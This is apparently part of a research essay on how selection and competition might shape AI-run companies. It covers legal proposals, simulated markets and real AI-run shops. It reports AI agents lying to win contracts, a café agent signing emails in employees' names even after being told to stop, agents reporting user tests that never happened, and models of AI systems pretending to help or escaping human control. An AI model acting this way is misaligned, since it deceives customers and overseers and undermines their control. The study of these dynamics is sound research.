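Organizations that use the same model can differ in their prompts, tools and records, and an organization can also combine several models. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine agents from several developers working together to speed up one household's internet connection. An organization that picks one of three models for each of five jobs can choose among 243 combinations, though many might perform almost identically.

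### Rewriting instead of replacement

Hannan and Freeman emphasized selection because they thought structural inertia kept organizations from changing as fast as their surroundings did. An AI-run organization might revise its rules and reassign its agents overnight. By Hannan and Freeman's reasoning, adaptation should then explain more of the change in a population of such organizations. If closures and copying raise the help desks' accuracy by 2 points a year, and each firm's own revisions raise it by 1 point a month, selection accounts for 2 of the year's 14 points.

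Branwen describes firms as learning at two levels, through bankruptcy and through internal planning. Bankruptcy is slow and wasteful, and rarely shows which of a firm's many decisions was wrong, but it reflects how the firm actually did. Planning is much faster but can be aimed at the wrong goal. AI speeds up planning, so a firm could also go wrong faster. Selection may still matter as a check on firms whose revisions improve their internal scores but lose them customers.

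Frequent rewriting also makes selection less effective. If an organization replaces a randomly chosen half of its methods every month, only about 0.02% of the original ones remain after a year. Closures at the end of the year would then do little to favour the methods that firms started with. They could still favour a procedure for revising methods, if the procedure itself stayed the same.

The other half of Hannan and Freeman's argument, that customers and investors prefer dependable organizations, could have the opposite effect. A hospital might refuse to buy from a supplier whose agents followed different rules every week, in which case suppliers that kept the same version for a year would do better. Licences, buildings and contracts would also still slow a move to a new market or technology.

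### Founding a company without people

The law could slow copying by requiring a person to take part in founding each company. But one person could sign the papers for many companies, and owners can already delegate many decisions to software. A company that needed no people might be able to found others without waiting for anyone.

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested a way to create one from an American limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. He set out four steps in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

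1. A founder forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

According to Bayern, Matthew Scherer objected to the last step, arguing that some statutes define an LLC as an organization of one or more persons, so courts would not let it continue without any. Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override the operative rules, and that New York's law specifies when an LLC can continue without members. But that law also sets a default time limit for appointing a new member, so it is weaker support for an LLC that stays memberless permanently.

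Bayern also offers ways around the problem. Two LLCs could admit each other as members before the founder leaves both, leaving each as the other's only member. Or an LLC could have 1,000 scattered members and require 990 of them to approve any change, with 20 paid in advance to vote no. He argues that only one state would need to accept such companies, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. A memberless company could then presumably found another, since one LLC can be a member of another.

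Many American companies are registered in Delaware, whose secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, reads the current rules more cautiously. According to Government Technology, she said an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC there because the rules contain various "human touches". Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware also requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons.

Delaware may create a new kind of company that an AI agent manages from day to day. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) describes the plan. It is by Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the project with the state. The new company's single member, a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately capitalized but would mostly not be liable for its debts. The legislature could consider the plan in January 2027.

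*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, a June 2026 draft bill of the Delaware General Assembly, would make copying AI-run companies slow. The applicant must be an entity organized in Delaware, show that the new company will have enough capital, and be able to terminate its AI agent. Each innovation needs a separate application, which a committee normally has 30 days to decide. If every company needed its own approval and applied for a successor on the day it opened, the programme's 30 months would allow about 30 generations. Waiting to see which companies did well would leave time for far fewer. An AI company would itself be a Delaware entity, so the bill's rules for members would determine whether it could be the member of another.

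Critics are more concerned about harm. James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote that the plan could protect AI companies from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. Limited liability would also affect selection, because an owner could found many risky companies, keep the ones that succeed and lose only the capital invested in the rest. The capital requirement would therefore partly determine how strongly selection favors risk.

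Other governments may set different limits. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced "non-human corporations" in 2026, but CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that the bill requires a human administrator. States also have a financial reason to compete for these companies. Fasken, a law firm, reports in *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The "AI Corporation"* (2026) that company fees and taxes make up about a third of Delaware's revenue, and that Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away.

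### What researchers would have to measure

To find out how strongly selection acts on AI-run organizations, researchers would need to know:

- **Descent:** which existing organization, if any, supplied a new one's prompts, tools and records, and how much came from elsewhere.
- **Heritability:** how closely offspring resemble their parents in each trait, compared with unrelated organizations that use the same base model. Without that comparison, a shared model would look like inheritance.
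- **The selection differential:** how the organizations that founders copy differ from the rest, measured over several periods, since a month's results may favour different traits from five years' results.
- **The length of a round:** the time from an organization's founding to its first copy, including any wait for licences, capital or customers.
- **Remaining variation:** how much organizations still differ, and how much of the difference comes from their base models.
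- **Internal change:** how much an organization rewrites itself before anyone copies it.

Researchers studying selection among AI-run organizations would have to decide what counts as one organization. Arbel and colleagues point out that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, so even the agents are hard to count. If one AI manager runs 500 registered companies with the same prompts and a shared bank balance, a register will list 500 organizations, but for most purposes they are one. If the manager closes 100 of them and opens 100 more, that may be an internal reorganization that a researcher would mistake for selection.

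## Experiments with competing AI agents and AI-run businesses

Researchers can rarely trace which real companies descend from which, but they can control descent in a simulation. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created a population of AI agents that earned money by answering arithmetic questions. Agents that ran out of money disappeared, and profitable ones were copied.

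### A market for arithmetic

Each run began with 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. In every round they all got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

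In one market, an agent was fined 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, it lost nothing for mistakes but paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt.

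The founding agents were badly suited to both markets. In the market with fines for errors, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The founders were right 37% of the time, so they lost an average of 215 units a round and could expect to last about five rounds. In the market with a charge for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, but the founders used about 309.

A third, neutral condition had no money. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

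| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per run | about 19 | about 48 | about 48 |
| Founders with descendants at the end | 5.1 of 20 | 1.3 of 20 | 6.7 of 20 |
| Largest family's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

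Nobody told the agents the payment rule, their balance or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rule either. Yet by the final rounds, the prompts in the first market included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the second included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". As with Alchian's travellers leaving Chicago, someone who knew the rules could have predicted the direction of change without assuming any agent planned it.

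### Separating selection from rewriting

The neutral condition tests whether Claude tends to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them, regardless of what the market rewards. In each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance (p = 0.117 after correcting for the number of tests), but it could also be a real bias in the rewriting.

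No agent's prompt changed during its life, so the second term of the Price equation contains only differences between parents and their offspring. In the neutral condition the covariance is zero on average, so any change comes from the second term and chance. Final accuracy was 27 points higher than in the neutral condition when the market fined errors, and 57 points lower when it charged for tokens. Both differences are statistically significant.

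The rewriting may therefore explain up to about half of the rise from 37% to 94%. Its share is probably smaller, because a neutral run involved about 48 replacements and a run in the market that fined errors involved only about 19. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection, since any bias in the rewriting seems to have pushed the percentage up.

The agents' ancestry also suggests selection. In eight of the token market's ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, which replaced about as many agents. The comparison is needed because most founders eventually have no descendants even under random removal, so a shrinking number of families doesn't by itself show selection.

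### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell in the token market, where wrong answers carried no penalty, because a model that writes out its working uses more tokens and also gets more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model rather than the market.

Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. The simple form of the breeder's equation predicts only the trait under selection, so a forecast based on it could have correctly predicted the fall in token use but missed the loss of accuracy. The survivors still weren't good at saving tokens. The average agent in the last round used 160 tokens an answer and lost 60 units a round, which was less than its ancestors had lost.

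Customers who checked the answers would presumably stop paying for a service that was wrong 90% of the time. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this for tasks that people verify, but point out that in some fields people can't or don't check the work. Most real AI systems also limit or charge for tokens.

### What the simulation assumed

Pilgrim and colleagues built inheritance into the experiment by having every replacement copy a profitable agent. A real founder might not know which competitor was most profitable, might not be able to see its prompt, or might prefer to write a new one. Choosing parents from the top five is closer to animal breeding than to selection by bankruptcy alone. The researchers also used a pilot to set the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction.

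The researchers did not let the agents trade with one another, set prices or compete for customers, so that they could rule out collusion and strategy as explanations. But each "firm" was only a prompt attached to a shared model, with no staff, reputation or licences, and the researchers tested only one model and one kind of task. The experiment shows that variation, inheritance and bankruptcy can be enough to change AI agents' behaviour in a few rounds. How often those conditions occur in real markets is part of the wider dispute over evolvable AI.

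### Teams compared with single agents

An AI-run organization may also behave differently from the models inside it, even without selection. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents built on the same model.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan for a situation modelled on a real case in which an American regulator had accused a company of breaking the law. In one, it had to propose how a regional bank could raise its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory lending. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers built software. One program recommended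 news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views, and the other selected which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the main model in the study, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on what Shen and colleagues call ethics. For the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on this scale, partly because they refused the job more often and a refusal earned a perfect score. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

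Another AI model did the scoring, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics or law.

After reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues propose two causes, division of labour and poor coordination. An agent with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, tended to do it without considering the harm the whole plan might cause, while an agent working alone saw the entire problem. Coordination was poor in both kinds of team. When one member of a consultancy team raised an ethical concern, others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve a colleague's work without looking further.

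The gap depended on the model:

- **Claude Sonnet 4** showed a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** nearly closed it in the consultancy tasks, from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, and in the sepsis task, from 0.15 to 0.01. In the news task the gap stayed at 0.14.
- **GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini** showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its teams ineffective.

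These results show an effect of organization rather than selection, because no team failed, grew or was copied, and the researchers had decided in advance which agents would work alone. Selection could act on the difference if clients hired whichever consultancy had the better business score. Teams built on Opus 4.1 would then displace single agents, and adherence to Anthropic's principles would fall, much as accuracy fell with token use. Something similar may already happen within a team, because members who object have less influence on the proposal once the others stop emailing them.

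### Training and self-revision

Competition can also change an AI agent through training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that an audience would prefer. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages. One method trained the models further on the messages that most of the audience chose. The second also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

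The trained models won somewhat more often, but they produced more harmful content in 18 of 20 comparisons. For example, after training with the second method, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which became slightly more popular but contained less disinformation after either kind of training.

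Some of the headline figures make the harm from competition look larger than it was. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised the share of misleading pitches only from 2.28% to 2.41%, while the other raised it to 2.60%. Real people preferred pitches from a trained Llama in 56% of 925 comparisons.

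Training produced the results in this experiment. It resembles selection in that the researchers kept some messages and discarded others, but the same two models remained throughout. If a company trained its sales agent this way, the company would be adapting.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents bid for a contract. Each had a private description of its true abilities and costs. A client agent chose between them based only on what they had said, and an auditor that could see the private descriptions counted the falsehoods. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own prompt.

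When the instructions didn't cover deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after one self-revision, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Both rates also rose for the other five models. Before any revision, between 84% and 94% of sessions, depending on the model, already contained at least one falsehood, so self-revision mostly made dishonest bidders more persuasive.

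Ying and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses it. The experiment had no population in which deceivers could become common, and each agent revised its prompt only once. It also had no reputations, so a bidder that lied to win a contract lost nothing when it failed to deliver.

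Agents told to revise towards honesty could also win, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest this way. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that honesty needs more elaborate rhetoric. But by their own count, the honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised freely. The honesty-guided agents did concentrate their false claims in fewer turns, so the instruction to be honest seems to have worked only partly.

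### Simulated companies that lose money

In *CEO Arena* (2026), AI agents ran simulated firms in competing line-ups, and 145 of 216 firms finished with a negative score for operating performance. Only 16 went bankrupt. As with the Indian weaving mills, poor performance rarely led to closure.

Performance also differed greatly by model. The agents called Astra and Sol averaged scores of about $117,000 and $98,000, Qwen averaged $8,000, and the other five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule-based competitor. If owners copied the firms with the best results, they might mainly be choosing a model rather than better prompts and procedures.

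### The office shop

In trials with real goods, AI-run businesses have needed human help. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company. Anthropic reported that in the first phase the agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and acted as the agent's wholesaler.

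The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and staff talked it into discounts. The agent ran the shop badly even though it had been given much more information about its situation than the agents in the arithmetic market had. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

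By December 2025, loss-making weeks at the shop had become rare. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given the agent better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures serve as an institution's memory.

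A second agent, installed as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when the agents made bad decisions. One employee stopped them from signing a contract for future onion deliveries, a type of contract that American law has banned since 1958.

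The shop improved because people gave it new models, tools and rules, which is adaptation and not selection.

### A shop, a café and a start-up

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the agent had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

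Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the agent writes that it makes most daily decisions alone but consults a human "Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and uncertain strategy. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and logs of who made each decision would be better.

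Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that month, run by an agent called Mona based on Google's Gemini. Associated Press (2026) reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its money left. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona's purchases included 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

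Some of its errors affected outsiders. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an employee's name, apparently to get a faster reply. After someone told it to stop, it did the same with another employee's name. Andon Labs formally employed the café's workers and said the café was a test, not a commercial venture. Such a business can stay open as long as its sponsor finds the results interesting, even if customers don't cover its costs.

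Fortune (2026) reports that in both businesses, a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries. Shen and colleagues' results are a reason to test such a system as a whole as well as its individual models.

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something similar in 2025 with HurumoAI, a start-up whose other founders and employees were AI agents. By his account, they produced a working app but also reported user tests that never happened. A joke about a company retreat led the agents to send each other so many messages that they used up their paid credit. They did little unless prompted. A computer science student helped Ratliff write software to keep their meetings short.

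### Whether any of them form a population with inheritance

Selection does not yet operate among these AI-run businesses. Project Vend expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, which could share its methods. But Anthropic opened the new branches because employees elsewhere felt left out, when the business could not reliably make a profit even on its most popular items. Success didn't determine which shop was copied, and there were no competing shops to choose from. Andon Labs also opened its café within weeks of its San Francisco shop, too soon to know whether the shop would make a profit.

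Spore.fun, a project by Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, comes closer. Each of its AI agents has a cryptocurrency token that people can buy. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent may produce two "child" agents when its token reaches a set valuation (the price of one token multiplied by the maximum number of tokens), and the rules eliminate agents that do badly. Holders of the parent's token vote on what the children will be like.

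In this arrangement, agents vary, their reproduction depends on success, and they have at least a way to pass on traits. But the votes also let people design the offspring, so a child could differ greatly from its parent. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) lists online attention among the pressures on the agents, so selection may favour those that attract speculators over those that do useful work.

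Others want agents to reproduce without a vote. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) outlines an agent that earns money online, pays for its own computing and launches copies of itself. In February, TBPN Digest (2026) described the developer Sigil Wen's attempt to build one, called an automaton, which can also edit its own code and switch to a newer model. Wen's rule for failure is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." This rule describes the design and is not evidence that selection has occurred.

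A field version of the arithmetic experiment would be easier to design than to run. Twenty vending machines could start with different prompts, and whenever one ran out of money, a copy of a profitable machine would replace it. In a second group, the experimenters would close and copy machines at random. If each round had to last six months to measure profits meaningfully, 25 rounds would take more than twelve years, and the owners would probably replace the underlying model many times before the end.

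## What selection predicts for populations of AI-run organizations

None of the AI-run businesses tried so far belongs to a population in which successful businesses are copied, so predictions about such populations rest on models and arguments. These differ mainly on whether selection would favour organizations that serve people.

### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%, so people mostly produce things for one another. Employers have to pay enough to attract staff, who spend the money on what they want. This keeps the economy tied to human wants even if no employer cares about those wants.

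If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, firms that insist on human decisions will lose business to firms that don't. Wages will then fall as a share of income, and workers will have less to spend. Governments that get their revenue from taxing AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that gain from the change can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

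The argument assumes that other income doesn't replace the wages people lose. A firm without employees may still depend on human customers. If people own shares in such firms or receive payments funded by taxes, their spending will continue to reward firms that sell what they want.

No single firm has much reason to protect that spending, however. Suppose a company replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI systems that cost $4 million. If the staff had spent 1% of their wages on the company's products, the company loses $100,000 in sales but saves $6 million. Other firms bear nearly all of the remaining loss in sales.

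How fast this happens is less certain, since selection among today's firms is often weak. If AI-run firms began with 5% of a market and grew 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest, they would reach half of it in about 29 years. With an advantage of 50 points, they would take about six. Existing firms could produce the same result sooner by replacing their own staff, which would be adaptation rather than selection.

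### Machines that make more machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show how machines that serve people could lose out even though profit-seeking firms own all the machines. In their market model, each machine's software divides the machine's output between consumer goods and new machines. Each machine copies its software onto the machines it makes. People can't change the software, but they control the electricity. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and turns the rest of its output into goods.

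Suppose a machine produces 1.5 units in each round. An efficient machine makes 1 machine and 0.5 units of goods, while one with a small coding error makes 1.01 machines and 0.49 units of goods. If buyers can't tell the two apart, both get the same electricity, and the faulty line grows by 1% a round. If there is one faulty machine per thousand efficient ones at the start, then even though no machine wants anything, the two kinds will be equally common after about 700 rounds.

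Transparency means buyers know how a machine's software will behave. With perfect transparency, the price of machines that copy themselves too much can fall to zero. A firm that owns one then gains little by running it long enough to make extra copies, so these machines stop spreading. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient economy can be stable in this case. If buyers know nothing about the software, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

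They reach the same conclusion if buyers observe a machine's output with any error, however small. Small deviations are hard to detect, and as they get smaller, the market's penalty shrinks faster than the copying advantage. Suppose a deviation of size d speeds up copying by d, while lower prices slow it by 50d². A deviation of 4% gains 4% and loses 8%, so it dies out. A deviation of 1% gains 1% and loses only 0.5%, so it spreads, and another small deviation can follow it.

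This result depends heavily on how machines get their software. If factories loaded a checked master copy onto every new machine, a faulty machine would still make extra machines, but they would not inherit its fault. The result also requires that errors can be very small, and it does not establish when the collapse would happen. Consumers might notice the growing shortage of goods and demand a change long before consumption reached zero.

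An AI-run company could behave like the faulty machine by spending more of its revenue on founding copies of itself and less on its customers. Audited software would help only if the new companies had to use it.

### When helping people pays

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people at some cost to their own replication, which they call aligned behaviour. Selection doesn't favour this behaviour for its benefits to humanity in general, because rival systems that contribute nothing share them. For selection to favour it, people have to direct their support to the systems that help them.

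In the model, systems of the same family share software and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once. People then restore some of them. A family in which some systems help people loses a little growth in normal times but recovers better after a failure, much as if it had bought insurance. If restoration is the only support people give, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

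p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1).

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each round of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of its resources that a system uses to help. People restore an aligned system with probability s and any other system with probability 1 − s, where s is greater than one half. The ratio a is the systems' ability to recover alone divided by the help people can give. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The table uses p = 0.02 and c = 0.1.

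| How accurately people choose (s) | Ability to recover alone (a) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Regular rewards favour alignment more effectively than rescue does. If people choose with 95% accuracy, extra resources worth about 11% of a system's normal earnings are enough to favour complete alignment. Customers who pay more for honest service provide such a reward, but only if they can recognize honesty.

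Alignment can still disappear later. Systems may put resources into recovering without human help, or become so numerous that the available help hardly affects each one. People may also stop checking, because checking takes effort and everyone else shares the benefit. Even if some alignment remains, it may be too little for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. In the model, systems that can't recover without human help are less dangerous, because a shrinking human population can't keep restoring them.

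Punishment can also fail to favor helpful systems if it is too weak or too harsh. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces a system's copies by 10%, pretending to help reduces them by 15%, and escaping human control reduces them by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems that don't pretend or escape. The penalty is the fraction of its copies that a system loses if evaluators judge it unhelpful. Helpful systems outcompete the others only when this penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that range, pretenders win because evaluators never catch them but sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake.

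The model leaves out selection through the human organizations that develop and deploy AI, so it doesn't apply directly to companies. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### Companies that hold together

Arbel and colleagues predict that selection would favour AI-run companies with coherent goals. They propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. An AI manager would hold a digital key to the company's property and could give other AI systems limited authority, such as permission to spend up to $100.

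An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, whatever they are. An AI that manages a company therefore has reason to give wide authority only to systems that share its goals. If it misjudges one, the two will each try to spend the company's resources before the other can, and the company will soon run out of money. The companies that remain should behave as if they had consistent goals, even if no person knows what the systems inside them want. Fines could then deter these companies, since losing money would make any goal harder to reach.

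Selection favors companies whose AI systems agree with one another only if internal conflict causes a large share of failures and nobody covers the losses. A company whose systems agree completely may still fail because it sells a bad product, and a divided company may survive on its owner's savings. Agreement among the systems also doesn't ensure that their goals are good. If they all agreed to cheat customers, selection against internal conflict would not remove the company, and it would take fines or lost sales to stop it.

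### Breeders, ecosystems and customers

The effect of selection also depends on who controls reproduction. In PNAS in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished breeder conditions from ecosystem conditions. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce, while in an ecosystem no one does. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July that AI is domesticated, not feral, as he and Simon Friederich had argued earlier.

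Domestication lets people refuse to copy systems that would harm them. It doesn't guarantee a good result, because breeders may overlook or accept side effects. For example, dog breeders who wanted flat faces also produced dogs that have trouble breathing.

Firms competing for customers fall between the two descriptions. An owner decides whether to copy an AI-run company, but the money to do so comes from thousands of customers who only want a loan or a translation. Customers select for what they can see, such as price and speed, and may unknowingly select for other traits. In the simulated market that charged for every token, accuracy collapsed although nobody had chosen inaccurate agents.

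Competition also acts on the owners. Suppose owners who refuse to copy misleading agents have 90% of a market, and owners who copy anything profitable have the other 10%. If the ratio of the second group's sales to the first group's grows by 10% a year, the second group will have about 43% of the market after 20 years and 66% after 30. Every agent would still be domesticated in the sense that its owner could shut it down.

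Boudry's description fits today's AI-run shops well, because their sponsors decided when to open them and could keep them open at a loss. In a large competitive market, his description would be more reassuring if customers or regulators could make misleading conduct unprofitable. The feral description would fit better if companies could pay for their own computing and start successor companies that no person could stop.

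### Conflict and collective action

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, show society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition. These scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that restrains it. He also points out that people respond to what they expect. For example, customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of mass unemployment could similarly lead to strikes or new laws before AI can do most jobs. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a social singularity.

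Jedlička's objection is a good reason not to treat the outcome of competition as inevitable. Organized firefighters helped bring civil service rules to American cities, and AI developers paused some training in 2026 despite close competition. But Kulveit and colleagues do expect people to try to protect their position through government and culture, and they expect companies to use their growing wealth against those efforts. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not that it would succeed.

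Timing matters because a strike has little force once the employer can manage without the strikers. Voters may keep their influence for longer because elections don't depend on who does the work. In a model of selection, successful opposition would change growth or failure rates. For example, a boycott that cut AI-run retailers' growth by 10 percentage points a year would cancel the advantage that took them to half of the market in 29 years. Researchers could check whether human-run firms last longer where unions and consumer groups are strong, after allowing for differences in wages and industry.

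### How law changes what is selected

Liability can make harmful conduct unprofitable, but only if the company has enough to lose. Suppose an AI-run delivery company saves $50,000 a year by skipping safety checks, which creates a 10% yearly chance of a $1 million accident. If it had to pay in full, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year, and careful companies would do better. But a company with limited liability and $100,000 in assets can lose at most $100,000, so its expected cost is only $10,000 a year. Someone who owned 100 such companies would lose about ten a year and could easily replace them from the savings. Skipping the checks becomes unprofitable only when each company has more than $500,000 to lose.

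Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability as the starting point, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They note that courts can already make owners pay personally if a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and they want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps.

Insolvency law affects whether a failed company's methods survive. If the owner can restart the next day with the same prompts, bankruptcy removes the company but hardly affects its methods. A liquidator could even spread them by selling the software to several buyers. A public register of owners, which Arbel and colleagues propose, would help lenders recognize someone whose companies keep failing, but it would also have to record each company's software to trace the methods. Insolvency rules can also weaken selection by letting lenders keep hopeless companies open.

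A licensing authority can keep dangerous companies out of a market before they harm anyone. It will favour companies that do well on whatever it checks, so its accuracy matters at least as much as its severity. In Lo and Zhao's example, a penalty of 90% favours pretending when evaluators err 10% of the time. By their formula, if evaluators cut their error rate to 5%, selection would favour real help at any penalty above about 11%, including a complete ban on copying.

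Arbel and colleagues propose eventually requiring AI agents to take important actions only through registered A-corps, and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials. If enough sellers complied, an unregistered agent would have trouble buying computing power, which would keep reproduction closer to breeder conditions.

Competition law can preserve the differences that selection acts on. If one company buys all its rivals and gives them the same software, customers no longer have a real choice. Limits on mergers would help prevent this, though separate companies may still rent the same model. Rules against driving out competitors can also reduce the reward for harming them. But a ban on selling below cost would not be enough, because in the earlier example of two firms with fixed costs, the one that overproduced still covered its costs while its rival lost money.

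### Conditional predictions

The predictions below depend on the strength of selection, copying fidelity and who does the selecting. Selection is strong if organizations with different traits differ greatly in how often they close, how fast they grow or how many copies they produce. Copying fidelity is high if new organizations closely resemble the ones they come from. Selection may be done by customers or by evaluators, such as regulators, funders and licensing authorities.

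Each prediction assumes that organizations keep their methods long enough for selection to affect them. A fair test would need a comparison group in which organizations close and are copied at random, as in the arithmetic experiment.

| Selection | Copying fidelity | Who selects | Expected traits | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | Customers | Low prices, speed and persuasiveness spread, while costly qualities that customers can't see decline | Those hidden qualities last for many rounds without legal protection |
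| Strong | High | Evaluators | Scores rise, and pretending spreads where it costs less than real compliance | Surprise inspections keep finding conduct as good as the scores suggest, even though pretending is cheaper |
| Strong | Low | Customers | Unpopular organizations close, but newcomers bring back many of the same faults | Newcomers improve round after round without better models or deliberate redesign |
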